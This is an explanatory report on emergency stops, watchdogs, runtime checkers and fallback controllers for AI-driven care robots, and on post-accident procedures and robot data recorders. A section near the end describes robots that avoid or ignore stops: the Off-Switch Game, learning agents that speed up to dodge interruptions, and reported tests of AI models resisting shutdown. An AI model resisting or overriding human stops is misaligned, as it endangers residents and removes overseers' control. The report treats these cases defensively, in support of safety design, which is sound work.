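A learned policy normally outputs movements whatever input it receives, whereas a conventional program that cannot find a cup can report an error. When *DeRail* replaced the camera images with a single uniform picture, the policies almost never completed a task, but the arms kept moving, some drifting sideways and others repeating the same motion. A covered camera could have the same effect on a care robot. A simple check outside the policy, confirming that new images keep arriving and are not blank, would detect the problem.

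Other failures look like normal operation. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, give the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The robot may have had an outdated position for the cup, chosen an unsuitable grip or moved too late, and an observer cannot tell which from the closed gripper. On a dressing robot, a closed gripper may be holding the sleeve, a fold of skin or nothing.

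A stop can put the robot in a situation that its training did not cover, such as a half-loaded spoon, a resident leaning to one side and a plate that someone has pushed away. In *CALVIN-MAX*, Pakdamansavoji (2026) measured how ten policies coped with unexpected changes, such as a moved object, a shifted camera or dimmed lights, in simulated chains of five instructions. Success on the affected instruction fell by 4.4 to 9.9 percentage points. Even when a policy completed that instruction, it was 5.0 to 16.8 points less likely to complete the next one with the change still in place.

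Changes to what the robot saw did 5.4 points less damage when they began mid-movement than when they were present from the start of the instruction. This difference disappeared when the researcher returned the arm to its starting position. So if someone knocks the camera during a meal, an arm that retreats and tries again may do worse than one that carries on. Retreating is still right when the fork is near a face, but somebody should check the camera before the next bite.

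### Four layers

Engineers worked on this problem before learned policies were common. In the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 publication by Sha, a capable but unverified controller does the work. A simpler, verified controller takes over when the machine approaches the edge of its safe range. Applied to a care robot, with a hardware stop underneath, the design works like this:

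1. The learned policy proposes a movement, for example to bring the fork 5 mm closer.
2. A checker compares the proposal with fixed limits on speed, force and position. It passes the movement on, reduces it or rejects it.
3. If the checker rejects a movement, or the policy stops sending any, a simple controller takes over and carries out the abort procedure.
4. The safety channel can halt the motors whatever the software does. It has its own sensors and logic, and its output goes straight to the drives.

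A watchdog connects these layers by treating silence from any of them as a reason to stop.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that machines are checked during operation because testing and verification beforehand cannot guarantee that they will meet only situations their designers anticipated.

The design also makes updates easier. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) explains that the safety argument should rest on the checker, so that developers can retrain or replace the policy without redoing the argument. The paper adds that a widely used way of certifying such systems violates the conditions that make this possible. Developers could also lose the benefit by testing the checker only on movements that one version of the policy tends to propose, because the next version may propose unsafe movements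 that the checker misses.

The checker can be small because checking many limits requires only simple readings. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) splits a robot's software into a large part that processes images and a small part that decides the final movement. The small part receives a brief summary of the scene and direct readings such as laser distances, and engineers can prove mathematically which of these inputs keep it within the limits. The researchers also ran their indoor navigation policy on a real Stretch robot. This approach works well for avoiding walls and furniture, but distance readings do not reveal a twisted strap or a grimace.

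The checker has to step in while there is still room to stop. An arm that moves at 0.1 m/s, reacts after 50 milliseconds and brakes at 2 m/s² needs 7.5 mm to stop, so the checker's boundary must lie at least that far in front of the point the fork must not pass. The checker also has to test each movement just before the robot makes it. If it approves a whole chunk of movements when the chunk arrives, the last movement may be based on an image of the resident that is more than a second old.

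In tests by Black and colleagues, a robot's protective stop worked independently of the AI policy driving the robot. They tried two ways of averaging successive chunks of the policy's actions. When they added 100 or 200 milliseconds of delay, the arms oscillated so violently that they triggered the stop. The stop could respond to the shaking without identifying the problem in the policy.

### Why the fallback must know the task

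*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes the usual fallback as a simpler, more conservative controller with safety properties that engineers understand well. In care, the conservative choice depends on the task. Holding still is cautious when a resident is in a sling but dangerous when a spoon is between someone's teeth. The fallback therefore needs information about which task the robot is doing and how far along it is.

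The fallback controller is not independent if it relies on the learned policy for information about the robot's situation. A policy that mistakes a table for the wheelchair would pass that mistake to the controller that is supposed to correct it. Simple sensors can supply much of the information the controller needs. A load cell in the lift shows whether the robot is carrying someone, a position sensor shows whether the sling is over the bed, and a force sensor shows whether something is gripping the fork. When these sensors disagree, the robot should hold whatever weight it is carrying and call a carer.

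Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) show in *RESCUE* how much the choice of fallback matters. They saved the state of a simulated robot at regular points during failed tasks and restarted it from each one many times. In some restarts, the policy continued. In others, a fixed script froze the arm, in some cases lowered it and opened the gripper, and then pulled the arm back. Of 66 failures, 14 included a point from which continuing was likely to succeed, and 33 included a point from which the script was likely to succeed.

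The script did not always help. When the researchers weakened the policy by adding noise to its movements, 50 of 51 failures were recoverable when the robot simply continued, compared with 43 when it ran the script. The study counted completed tasks and involved no people. If a robot were holding up a resident's leg, a script that opens the gripper would drop the leg.

Eide and Holt distinguish between withdrawing a robot's permission to act and physically stopping it. Handing control to a fallback also applies this distinction, because the policy loses control at once but the motors stay powered so the fallback can set the resident down.

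### How to build a watchdog

A watchdog, which relies on an "all clear" sent at regular intervals, can fail in several ways. Some are well documented for Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics. According to the company's *E-Stop Service*, the operator's tablet or computer has to check in with the robot regularly, and the motors get power only while it does.

Each reply from the robot contains a new number, and the next check-in has to return that number with every binary digit flipped. A wrong answer does not reset the timer. This guards against a crashed program that keeps sending its last message, because the old answer won't match the new number.

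When a check-in is late or the operator asks for a stop, one setting cuts the robot's motor power at once. Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* warns that this makes the robot drop, and recommends a setting in which the robot first tries to stop and sit down. Changing the stop service's configuration while the motors are running also cuts the power abruptly, which can surprise users.

The response can also become stronger as the silence continues. Boston Dynamics' *Keepalive Service* gives an example in which the robot records the event after 10 seconds, starts to return by itself after 15, switches off its motors after 25 and shuts down completely after 60. That is reasonable for a robot inspecting an empty building, but a care robot would need much shorter times and different actions. It might pause after half a second, then start the abort procedure and call a carer after two seconds. It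 should switch off its motors only once the resident's weight is on a bed or chair.

The time limit deserves the most attention. One kind of check-in on Spot allows a limit of up to 65,530 seconds, or about 18 hours, and since software version 3.3 the robot can run without this service. This helps developers, but a care home should make sure that nobody can change the limit without authorisation. If the limit is too short, every brief radio dropout interrupts a meal. The designers of the Washington feeding arm chose half a second.

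A watchdog detects only late or missing signals, so it will not catch a policy that steers the fork towards an ear while sending its signals on time. It will also miss a freeze in one part of the program if another part keeps sending the signal. A better design sends the signal only after a new image has arrived, the policy has produced a movement and the checker has examined it.

### A stop through the app or through a wire

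Spot has a physical stop button at the rear of its body as well as a software stop. DroneDeploy's *E-Stop*, a guide from a company whose software works with Spot, says that pressing the button cuts power to the motors. Boston Dynamics calls the software stop a "secondary" mechanism, since a stop command travels over the network and may not get through. If it doesn't, the program that sent it receives an error message, according to the company's programming manual.

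| | Stop through an app or network | Stop wired to the drives |
|---|---|---|
| Path | Phone, wireless network, robot's computer, motor controller | Button, safety relay, drives |
| If the connection breaks | The request is lost, and a watchdog has to notice | The current in the stop circuit ends, and the robot stops |
| If the robot's computer freezes | The stop may not work | The stop works |
| Reach | Anywhere with a connection | As far as the cable |
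| Possible response | Any abort procedure the software offers | Usually a halt, with or without power |

In a typical wired stop circuit, a small current flows during normal operation, and pressing the button interrupts it. A torn cable also interrupts the current, so the fault is immediately apparent.

Some physical buttons rely on a computer rather than a wired stop, though. The resident's button on the Washington feeding arm works through a laptop, and the stop on the humanoid that Ding and colleagues tested works through the robot's own computer. Buyers should ask what the stop signal passes through between the button and the motors.

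A care robot should have both an app stop and a wired stop, with the wired stop taking priority. Someone in a bed across the room can use the app to start a gentle abort procedure specific to the task, while the wired stop still works after the computer has crashed.

### What both stops may share

Two stops protect a resident better than one only if they fail for different reasons. As an invented example, suppose each fails once in 1,000 uses. If the failures are independent, both fail once in a million uses. If 5 per cent of the failures have a shared cause, both fail about once in 20,000 uses, which is 50 times as often. This is why engineers look for shared parts before they add a third button.

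| Shared part | What can happen | How to separate the stops |
|---|---|---|
| Power | One flat battery disables the arm, its computer and its sensors | A reserve battery for the brakes, the safety logic and a slow descent |
| Network | One failed router cuts off the policy server, the app and the wireless button | A direct link for the stop, and a watchdog on the robot |
| Computer | One crash takes down the policy, the checker and the watchdog together | A separate safety controller |
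| Software | Identical copies make the same error | A second program with a different design |
| Remote access | An intruder steers the robot and blocks the stop | No remote way to release a stop or raise a limit |

*GURU* cites experience from digital control systems in nuclear plants, where the main concern about several systems failing together is a fault shared by every copy of a program. The established defence is to use systems with different designs. Running the same learned policy on two computers and comparing the results would therefore catch a broken computer but not a bad decision by the policy, since both computers would make the same one.

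An intruder could also do harm by stopping a robot. A single network message that freezes every robot in a care home could leave some residents hanging in slings. A stop sent over the network should start the abort procedure and leave the motors powered. Only someone in the room should be able to cut the power.

### Detecting that the policy is failing

Researchers are also building detectors that monitor the policy itself. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) break the activity inside a policy's neural network into thousands of features. They name a feature, for example "gripper near the bowl", only if it reliably coincides with that situation in new recordings. The detector raises an alarm when, for several frames in a row, the named features differ from their pattern in successful attempts.

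Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested simpler detectors too. One counts how long it has been since the gripper last moved by more than a centimetre.

| Detector | Test | Failures caught | False alarms | Timing of the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named features | π0.5, simulation | 99% | 3% of successful attempts | Median 10 steps after the failure began |
| Named features, best version | π0.5, real arm, pot and lid | 8 of 11 | One | Median 2 seconds before the operator stepped in |
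| Lack of progress | OpenVLA-OFT, simulation | 88% | 7% | On average at step 133 of 220 |
| Lack of progress | π0.5, simulation | 52% | 7% | On average at step 129 of 220 |

The detector performs much worse on the real arm than in simulation. In another real task, stacking cups, the feature detector caught every failure on the second cup but none on the first, where the operator had stopped the attempt before the arm reached any state the detector had learned to recognise. The real tests were small, and the results for the main versions of the detector were consistent with guessing. The system also writes a short explanation of each failure, but this was correct for only three of the eight stove failures that the researchers could score, so a carer should treat it as a hint.

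Detection rates can overstate how well a detector works. All the failures in *RESCUE* ran until the time limit, so a rule based only on the length of an attempt separated failures from successes perfectly. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) scores detectors by their false alarms and their average reaction time. That average leaves out failures the detector misses, so a detector that catches only the obvious ones can appear fast.

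Detectors can also perform worse on new tasks. One detector in *RESCUE*, which the researchers had set to raise false alarms in 5 per cent of successful attempts, raised them in 26.5 per cent when the tasks were new. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) combines a detector for erratic movements with one for a robot that moves calmly but makes no progress, and warns that acting on either alarm can increase false alarms. Two independent detectors with false alarm rates of 3 per cent each would have a combined rate of almost 6 per cent.

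*RESCUE* also examines whether acting on an alarm is worthwhile, assuming that every alarm ends the attempt and starts a new one. Even a detector that spotted every failure immediately could then raise false alarms in only 2.0 to 3.3 per cent of successful attempts before the needless restarts outweighed the benefit of stopping failed attempts early.

Those costs cover only time and restarts. In care, a missed failure can injure someone, which changes the calculation. If p is the share of tasks that become harmful, d the share of these that the detector catches in time, and w the number of needless stops that are as bad as one injury, the highest acceptable rate of false alarms is

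f = p/(1 − p) × d × w

With one harmful task in 1,000, a w of 100 and a detector that catches 90 per cent in time, this gives about 9 per cent. The 90 per cent counts only alarms that come early enough. When a policy continued by itself after an alarm, every real detector in *RESCUE* was late in more than half of the cases the researchers could compare, meaning that the alarm came after the last point from which the policy would probably have recovered.

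Detectors like these can make a robot safer by slowing it down, asking the resident a question, calling a carer or handing over to the fallback, but they do not replace certified protection. They learn from known failures, and they often use the same cameras and computer as the policy, so one fault can disable both. Their error rates are also far too high. If a resident eats 72 bites a day and the policy fails on one bite in 100, a detector that misses 1 per cent of failures will miss one about every 139 days. Most of these misses would only leave the fork empty, but engineers expect a certified stop to fail once in millions of hours. A detector should therefore be able to trigger a stop but never to cancel or delay one.

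### Could a robot have a reason to avoid the stop?

The policies in *DeRail* kept moving because they had learned to imitate recordings and continuing fit the pictures, not because they were resisting. But a robot that plans ahead to maximise a score, such as the number of meals it completes, has an incentive to avoid being stopped, because a stop lowers the score.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) models a robot that is considering an action but does not know whether the person wants it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off. If the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A well-informed person allows the good action and stops the bad one, so letting the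 person decide is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot therefore benefits from leaving the switch alone because it is unsure what the person wants.

The advantage shrinks when the person makes mistakes. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e in either case, letting them decide is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

If the person errs in 10 per cent of cases, the expected value of deferring to them is 5. If they err in 40 per cent, it is 2, the same as acting without asking. When the possible gain and loss are equal, deferring is better than acting without asking only if the person's error rate is lower than the probability that the action is harmful. A robot that is 95 per cent sure its action is beneficial would therefore defer only to someone who errs less than 5 per cent of the time.

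Whether a care robot obeys a stop should not depend on its own calculation of whether the stop is needed. A robot could calculate that a resident with dementia often presses the button needlessly and conclude that it should ignore her, while being wrong about its own abilities.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) deals with robots that keep learning while in use. If each stop counts as a failed meal, a feeding robot could learn to bring the fork in faster, leaving residents less time to press the button. The paper calls a learning system safely interruptible if interruptions do not change what it eventually learns to do. It shows that Q-learning, a common method, has this property under certain conditions, because it values each action by the best that could follow rather than by what the interruption forced the robot to do. Another method, Sarsa, needs a modification.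 However, a stop may also mean that the resident dislikes how the robot moves, which a safely interruptible robot would not learn from the stop itself. Staff should therefore review the stops and decide what the robot ought to learn from them.

Researchers have also reported tests in which AI models resisted shutdown, which is one more reason to put the stop where the model cannot change it.

### What a hardware stop settles

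Once pressed, a hardware stop connected directly to the drives prevents the policy's commands from moving the motors, even if the policy is making errors, has crashed, is under an intruder's control or is pursuing the wrong goal. People can rely on the stop without understanding the neural network. This protection ends when someone releases the stop, so the software must have no way of releasing it.

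Someone or something still has to notice the danger and trigger the stop. Stopping the robot also does not ensure the resident's safety, because a raised arm or a person in a sling can still fall. The stop affects only one robot, so if a single policy server drives six in a care home, the other five keep running with the same fault. Staff then need a way to withdraw the policy from all of them, with each robot completing the abort procedure for its own task.

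A care home can test much of this before a robot touches anyone. Staff can put a weighted dummy in the resident's place and press the wired button while the AI is moving the arm, then repeat the test with the network switched off and again with the AI's computer unplugged. Each time, the robot should stop and leave the dummy somewhere a person could safely stay.

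## What should happen after a stop, and how are injuries investigated?

When a robot stops in the middle of a task, the carer may want to find out what went wrong, or get it going again because lunch is getting cold. Both can wait until the resident is safe. A sensible order is:

1. Free the resident and support their weight, using the abort procedure or the manual release.
2. Check for injury and call for medical help if in doubt.
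3. Comfort the resident and explain what happened.
4. Take the robot out of use.
5. Save its data.
6. Tell the manager and the family.
7. Decide whether the robot may work again, and on what conditions.

A robot that stopped by itself may restart by itself, because some protective stops end when the sensor clears. Before reaching in, the carer should press the emergency stop, which keeps the robot stopped until someone resets it. She needs to know beforehand that pressing it will not remove support from the resident. With two carers, one can stay with the resident while the other deals with the robot.

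Bystanders may try to use or fix a robot after an accident. Webb, Dumitru and colleagues (2021), in *Role-Play as Responsible Robotics*, asked 22 people to imagine finding an elderly neighbour, Rose, on the floor beside her robot, which had lost its internet connection. All of them sought medical help, and most tried to get the robot to call for it or do something else useful. Seven tried to find the fault or reconnect the robot, for instance by looking for a reset button. In a real accident, this might have set the robot moving next to an injured woman or erased evidence. The participants knew the study was about robots, which may have drawn their attention to the robot. Even so, a care home should give staff and visitors a way to call for help that does not depend on the robot.

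### Injuries that show later

A resident who says she is fine may still be hurt. Bruises can take a day or more to appear, so carers should check the skin wherever the robot touched her, and check again the next day. If she takes blood thinners and may have hit her head, she needs a prompt medical assessment even if she feels well, because bleeding inside the skull can develop over hours or days. Drowsiness, vomiting, a worsening headache and new confusion are warning signs. If she has dementia, someone who knows her has to judge whether the confusion is new.

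Bones can break without a fall or any other visible accident. Bessler, Prange-Lasonder and colleagues (2020), in *Occurrence and Type of Adverse Events*, describe a patient with partial paralysis who trained in a robot that moves the legs on a treadmill. The patient completed 18 half-hour sessions without any unusual event, then complained of knee pain at the start of the nineteenth. A scan showed a broken shinbone.

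In *Locomotor training using an overground robotic exoskeleton in long-term manual wheelchair users*, a participant broke both heel bones after two introductory sessions and one training session, although an experienced physiotherapist had screened everyone. *Exoskeletal-Assisted Walking in Veterans With Paralysis* reports two heel fractures related to the exoskeleton, both of which happened when the person first stood up and stepped. X-rays suggested that the bones might already have been broken. The researchers added foot X-rays to the screening and saw no further fractures caused by the device.

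Many people in these studies had little feeling in their legs, and many residents have fragile bones or cannot report pain. New swelling or a refusal to stand in the days after a stop should therefore prompt an examination, even if nobody saw the robot do anything wrong.

Comforting the resident is part of the same check. The carer can briefly explain that the robot has stopped and will stay off, then ask where it hurts. A resident with dementia may forget the event but still tense up when the robot next approaches, so whoever is on duty then needs to know what happened.

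### Leaving the robot as it is

The time after a stop is dangerous for carers too. *Robot Accident Investigation*, by Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, cites a Finnish study of 25 severe accidents with robots and similar machines between 1989 and 2006, three of them fatal. Many happened while someone was dealing with a fault, and only about 20 per cent happened while the machine was running automatically without a disturbance.

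A carer should put a sign on the robot, note the time and photograph its position before anyone moves it. Straps, utensils and clothing involved in the accident should stay with the robot, and nobody should clean it or restart its software.

A robot's data recorder may not keep its data for long, because recorders usually have limited space and overwrite their oldest entries. According to Winfield and colleagues, an aircraft recorder typically keeps 17 to 25 hours, and a car's may keep as little as 30 seconds. A robot that goes back to work after an incident could therefore overwrite the record of it. The maker should tell staff how to copy the log, and whether switching the robot off preserves the data or loses any that has not yet been saved.

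Human memories fade even sooner. When Webb and colleagues asked participants to recount the scene a few minutes later, several did not recall the robot talking to them or moving closer, even when prompted. Each witness should write down what they saw before discussing it with the others.

The manager and the family should hear the same day what the robot was doing, what staff saw and what nobody knows yet. The manager also has to check whether the law requires a report.

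### Who may reset the robot?

A carer in the room should release an emergency stop, but whether she may decide alone to restart the robot depends on what happened.

| What happened | Checks before the robot works again | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| The resident paused it | The resident is ready | Resident |
| Emergency stop with an obvious, harmless cause, such as an elbow on the button | Resident unhurt and willing; straps, utensil and path in order; old movements cleared from the queue | Carer in the room |
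| Contact without injury, or a stop nobody can explain | Log saved and read; same task completed with a dummy, including a test of the stop | Manager, with someone the maker has trained |
| Injury, failed stop or unplanned movement | Cause found and corrected; same tests passed; resident or their representative agrees | Manager and maker, after an investigation |

Staff in a care home under pressure will be tempted to put too many stops in the second row. A stop belongs in the third row if a carer cannot name its cause in one sentence.

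A robot can return to work under certain conditions. In April 2025, the French company Wandercraft warned users that its Atalante X exoskeleton could lose its sideways balance and make the patient fall. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Atalante X* (2025) lists three affected devices in the United States. The company promised extra training and instructions by 1 May. Until then, only certified operators were to work with the exoskeleton, keeping at least one hand on its handles throughout the session.

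The FDA gave "use error" as the cause, and the measures fit that finding, since they change what operators do. They would be a weak response to a mechanical fault, because an operator whose attention slips for a second may not catch a falling machine. They also require one trained person for the whole session, and a rehabilitation clinic can provide that person more easily than a care home can.

The first sessions after a restart also need extra attention. *Clinical Application of Wearable Devices in Stroke Rehabilitation*, a 2026 review of 38 studies, found that adverse events were most common when people first wore a device and after training became more intense. A robot that has been out of use should therefore restart with short, slow tasks and a carer beside it.

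### How staff can practise

A carer who has only read about the manual release will probably fumble with it when a resident is hanging in a sling. Drills should cover the whole sequence, from pressing the button to copying the log, and should use no more staff than a night shift has.

Care homes could borrow a method from researchers who stage robot accidents. Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, fully brief only the volunteer who plays the victim. The others know their own roles but not the plot, so they come upon the accident unprepared. At the moment of the accident, the stage manager halts the action and helps the victim into position so that nobody falls.

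In a care home drill, a colleague could play the resident for tasks where the robot bears no weight, and a weighted dummy could be used for lifts. The person running the drill can disable one part each time, such as the battery, the handset or the network, and time how long the carers take to get the dummy onto a bed. If they take longer than the few minutes a person may safely spend in a sling, the home should not use the robot on that shift.

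Carers can do some of their practice without a robot. Webb and colleagues ran role-plays using a narrator, a few drawings and a video call, and most took 25 to 45 minutes. A home with 30 carers who practise in groups of three every three months would hold 40 half-hour drills a year, using 60 hours of staff time.

### The ethical black box

Air accident investigators rely on flight data recorders. In 2017, the robotics researcher Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed an equivalent for robots, which they call an ethical black box because they consider it unethical not to have one. UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?* reports that they want a law requiring one in all robots.

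Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, turned the idea into a draft standard. The recorder can log the following, each entry with a date and time:

- the position the software demanded from each motor, and the position it reached
- readings from touch, distance, motion and temperature sensors
- battery level and wireless connection
- sound clips and still pictures
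- commands to the robot and its replies
- the robot's decisions, with a reason where the software supplies one

By default, it records motors and nearby obstacles every two seconds and takes a picture every ten. It logs commands as they occur. When the memory is full, it overwrites the oldest records.

Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that a fault in the recorder cannot affect how the robot moves. The draft acknowledges that one proposed use would break this rule, because a robot has to read the recorder to answer the question "Why did you just do that?" from its own log. A separate program could answer the question from a copy of the log without sending anything back to the controller.

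The draft suits a small robot on wheels better than one that touches people. A feeding arm moving at 0.1 m/s travels 20 cm between two entries, and the force peak of a collision lasts only a few milliseconds, so it could fall between entries. The draft has no standard field for force or joint torque, so a maker would have to record them in a field reserved for its own use. It also has no field for a stop button. In the draft's example, a user's "Halt" appears as a text command, but if someone pressed a wired button that bypasses the computer, the log might show only that the motors had stopped. Most fields are optional, so a recorder could comply while logging little more than the time.

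A care robot needs a recorder that samples force and position much more often around each stop and notes who or what triggered the stop. The recorder would also hold sound and pictures from intimate care. Overwriting helps protect privacy, because recordings are deleted automatically unless staff save them after an accident.

### A staged accident: the frozen exoskeleton

Winfield's team tests whether such a recorder helps by acting out accidents with real robots and having outside investigators work out what happened. In February 2024, they used an arm exoskeleton from Tribonix. It weighs 6.2 kg, and its motors bend and straighten the elbows so the wearer can carry up to 6 kg. The makers designed it for rehabilitation, but the acted accident is set in a warehouse.

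Paul, who wears the exoskeleton, lifts boxes onto high shelves while his colleague Mike supervises. They quarrel and scuffle, and Mike falls and hurts his back. Mike says Paul used the exoskeleton's strength to push him, which Paul denies. Mike goes home. Paul's manager urges him to take a break, but he carries on without waiting for another supervisor. A box falls on his face, and a second supervisor finds him unconscious on the floor. The paramedic cannot move Paul's injured arm because the exoskeleton has gone stiff, and taking it off delays the medical checks.

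Paul later says that the box had almost reached the shelf when it fell, and that the exoskeleton kept him from shielding his face. His manager suspects he was upset and made a wrong movement.

The team had deliberately disconnected the power while the volunteer playing Paul was not moving a box. The two investigators did not know this. They inspected the scene, interviewed everyone and then examined the log, which held 12 readings per second. Six were the position, torque and temperature of each elbow. The other six came from the muscle sensors and the commands derived from them.

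Every value in the log dropped to zero when Paul fell, so the investigators concluded with high confidence that the exoskeleton had lost power. They also criticised Paul's decision to work unsupervised. Without the log, they might have accepted his manager's theory that he had made a wrong movement. *Robot Accident Investigation* cites the term "moral crumple zone" for the risk that a person takes the blame for a failure largely outside their control.

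The investigators could not be confident about whether Paul had pushed Mike in the scuffle, because an unplanned minor fault that day kept the recorder from capturing the muscle signals. The log showed no arm movement at the time, which suggested that Paul had not pushed him.

They made four recommendations:

1. Co-workers should always keep a minimum distance from the wearer.
2. A senior manager's instruction to stop work or wait for a supervisor should be binding.
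3. A fail-safe system should prevent the exoskeleton from freezing under load when the power fails.
4. An alarm should warn the wearer when the muscle sensors fail.

In care settings, the third is the most important and the hardest to carry out. An exoskeleton that went limp instead of freezing would drop the load, so it has to lower the load slowly and then let a helper move the arm by hand.

In the discussion afterwards, the investigators also noted that a row of zeros in the log can mean either that the robot has lost power or that the recorder has failed. They therefore suggested a "heartbeat", a regular entry confirming that the robot is powered up and working. They found the muscle data hard to interpret, and wished they had an exoskeleton expert on the team and software to plot or replay the log. They wondered whether they should have read the log before the interviews, which would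 have let them ask more pointed questions, but a log records only part of what happened and can mislead people who see it first.

### The assisted-living case

The team's other main story is set in a retirement complex, where Rose climbs on a chair to reach a cupboard and falls. Her robot should call for help after a fall but doesn't, and a neighbour finds her on the floor while the robot wanders about.

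*Robot Accident Investigation* works through a fictional inquiry into this case using why-because analysis. Investigators link events in a diagram and test each link by asking whether the later event would still have happened without the earlier one. They also add to the diagram things that should have happened but did not.

The diagram has two parts, because there were two mishaps. Rose's fall followed from her climbing on the chair, and the robot did not cause it. The missing alarm had several causes:

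- Rose was too weak to call out to a robot more than two metres away.
- A cleaner's disinfectant had almost certainly damaged the robot's sensors.
- The robot had lost its connection to the hub that links the sensors in the flat.
- Rose had forgotten her alarm bracelet, which would have failed anyway because it used the same hub.

The robot had asked aloud for help with its connection, but Rose probably did not understand the problem. The recommendations, in order of priority, are to add a backup link through the mobile phone network, send fault messages to an engineer instead of Rose, use a hub that can make emergency calls itself, fit better microphones, give a daily reminder to wear the bracelet, and keep disinfectant off the robot. Avoiding disinfectant is difficult in a care home that has to control infections, so the maker should instead supply a robot that staff can disinfect.

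The researchers then staged the case with Pepper, a humanoid robot on wheels. After a pilot in April 2022, they held the full event in July with five volunteers and two investigators, one an expert in accidents and the other in robot safety. According to RoboTIPS (2025), the project's news page, the investigators correctly deduced the robot's role in the accident. The two investigators in the pilot had also done so, although Winfield (2022), in *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box*, notes that the witnesses were not always reliable. He withheld the detailed findings so that the next volunteers would not know the story in advance.

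In 2023, the team rehearsed a new scenario in April and ran it officially in June, this time about psychological harm. In it, a girl had grown attached to a toy robot dog, and a software virus changed the dog's behaviour. The team staged only the investigation, to avoid distressing a child, and the investigators again found the cause using the log and witnesses.

Staging is useful because the organisers know the right answer. But the investigators had the log in each of these exercises, so the results don't show how well they would have done without it.

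### Who should investigate?

For a serious accident, *Robot Accident Investigation* recommends a team with an independent lead investigator, independent experts on robots and on how people interact with them, a senior manager from the site, a senior engineer from the maker and, if needed, a health specialist. The maker is often the only party that can read the log, but it has an interest in the outcome, so the independent members should receive a copy of the raw data before the maker interprets it.

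Five people are too many to investigate a bruise. Airlines and hospitals handle most minor incidents and near misses with a local review that takes days or weeks. These reviews cover far more events than major inquiries do. According to the chapter, over two million safety incidents are reported in England's health service each year, and about 50,000 of them, or one in 40, cause moderate to severe harm or death.

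Aviation also separates learning from blame, and investigators' findings may not be used to punish staff. This matters for stop buttons because a carer who hesitated for ten seconds before pressing one is unlikely to admit it if the manager who reads her statement also writes her appraisal. Yet her hesitation may be the most useful fact in the case. Few care homes have a separate safety team, so a reviewer from another home could take the statements. Families can still hold someone responsible through a separate process.

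### What the accident records contain

Published records mainly cover robots that train people to walk, and few come from care homes. The review by Bessler and colleagues covers stationary machines that support the patient with a harness. It includes 50 studies with 985 participants, and 18 of the studies reported adverse events. The reviewers counted more than 169 events, affecting 79 to 124 people, or 8 to 13 per cent of participants.

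More than half the events were injuries or discomfort affecting the skin and the tissue beneath it, mostly from cuffs, straps and harnesses. Another 40 involved muscles, joints or bones, and 21 involved circulation, mainly changes in blood pressure. The reviewers rated three events as severe: the broken shinbone, an open wound and a damaged tendon.

Some trials of exoskeletons also counted sessions, which allows a rough comparison. *Safety & efficacy of a robotic hip exoskeleton on outpatient stroke rehabilitation* covers a device for people recovering from a stroke. *Multicentric investigation on the safety, feasibility and usability* tested the ABLE exoskeleton with people who had spinal cord injuries. *Randomized, crossover clinical trial on the safety, feasibility, and usability* compared the ABLE device with ordinary leg braces.

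| Device | Sessions | All adverse events | Events related to the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hip exoskeleton | 738 | 34 | 6 possibly, including one fall |
| ABLE, first trial | 242 | 81 | 8, no falls or fractures |
| ABLE, second trial | 100 | 17 | 1 skin injury; others not separated here |
| Leg braces, second trial | 100 | 31 | 4 skin injuries; others not separated here |

The last two rows are the most informative because the researchers assessed both devices the same way. These rows suggest that the exoskeleton was no more harmful than the braces it might replace, at least under supervision.

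The US regulator, the FDA, collects reports on devices in everyday use. Its *Total Product Life Cycle* lists 17 reports on powered exoskeletons, with two each in 2021 and 2022, one in 2023, and six each in 2024 and 2025. Broken bones are the most common injury. In seven reports, nobody identified a problem with the device or its use, and four lacked sufficient information. A battery problem appears in two reports, a fire in two, and a device tipping over in one.

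Complaints of lower-leg injuries led to a recall of the ReWalk exoskeleton in 2017, according to a database kept by ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists. The maker's *ReWalk Important Safety Information* reports fractures in under 4 per cent of users.

### Did anyone press stop?

These figures don't show whether anyone used a stop or whether it helped. The FDA's forms have no field for this. According to *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016), a report gives the device, the dates and the type of event (malfunction, injury, death or other), followed by free text. A stop would appear only if the writer thought to mention it. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* sorts such reports into 27 main kinds of device problem, which describe what went wrong with the device, not how people responded.

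Researchers often classify events by injury too. *Retrospective safety evaluation of the atalante exoskeleton in a clinical setting* uses these categories: muscles and bones, skin, circulation, pain and fractures. The first ABLE trial separately recorded faults that hurt nobody as device deficiencies, the only category that might include a successful stop.

Injury records are poor evidence of successful stops, because if a carer halts a lift before a twisted strap hurts someone, there is no injury to report. The records mostly contain accidents in which the stop failed, came too late or was never used, so stop buttons judged by them would seem nearly useless. Finding out how often stops work requires a record of every press, including the needless ones, with the time, the task, who or what triggered it, what the robot did and how the resident was afterwards. The data from the six campus meals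 with the Washington feeding arm come closest to this, but they include only three presses.

### Why nobody can calculate a rate

The danger of care robots could be measured as injuries per use, but neither the number of injuries nor the number of uses is available.

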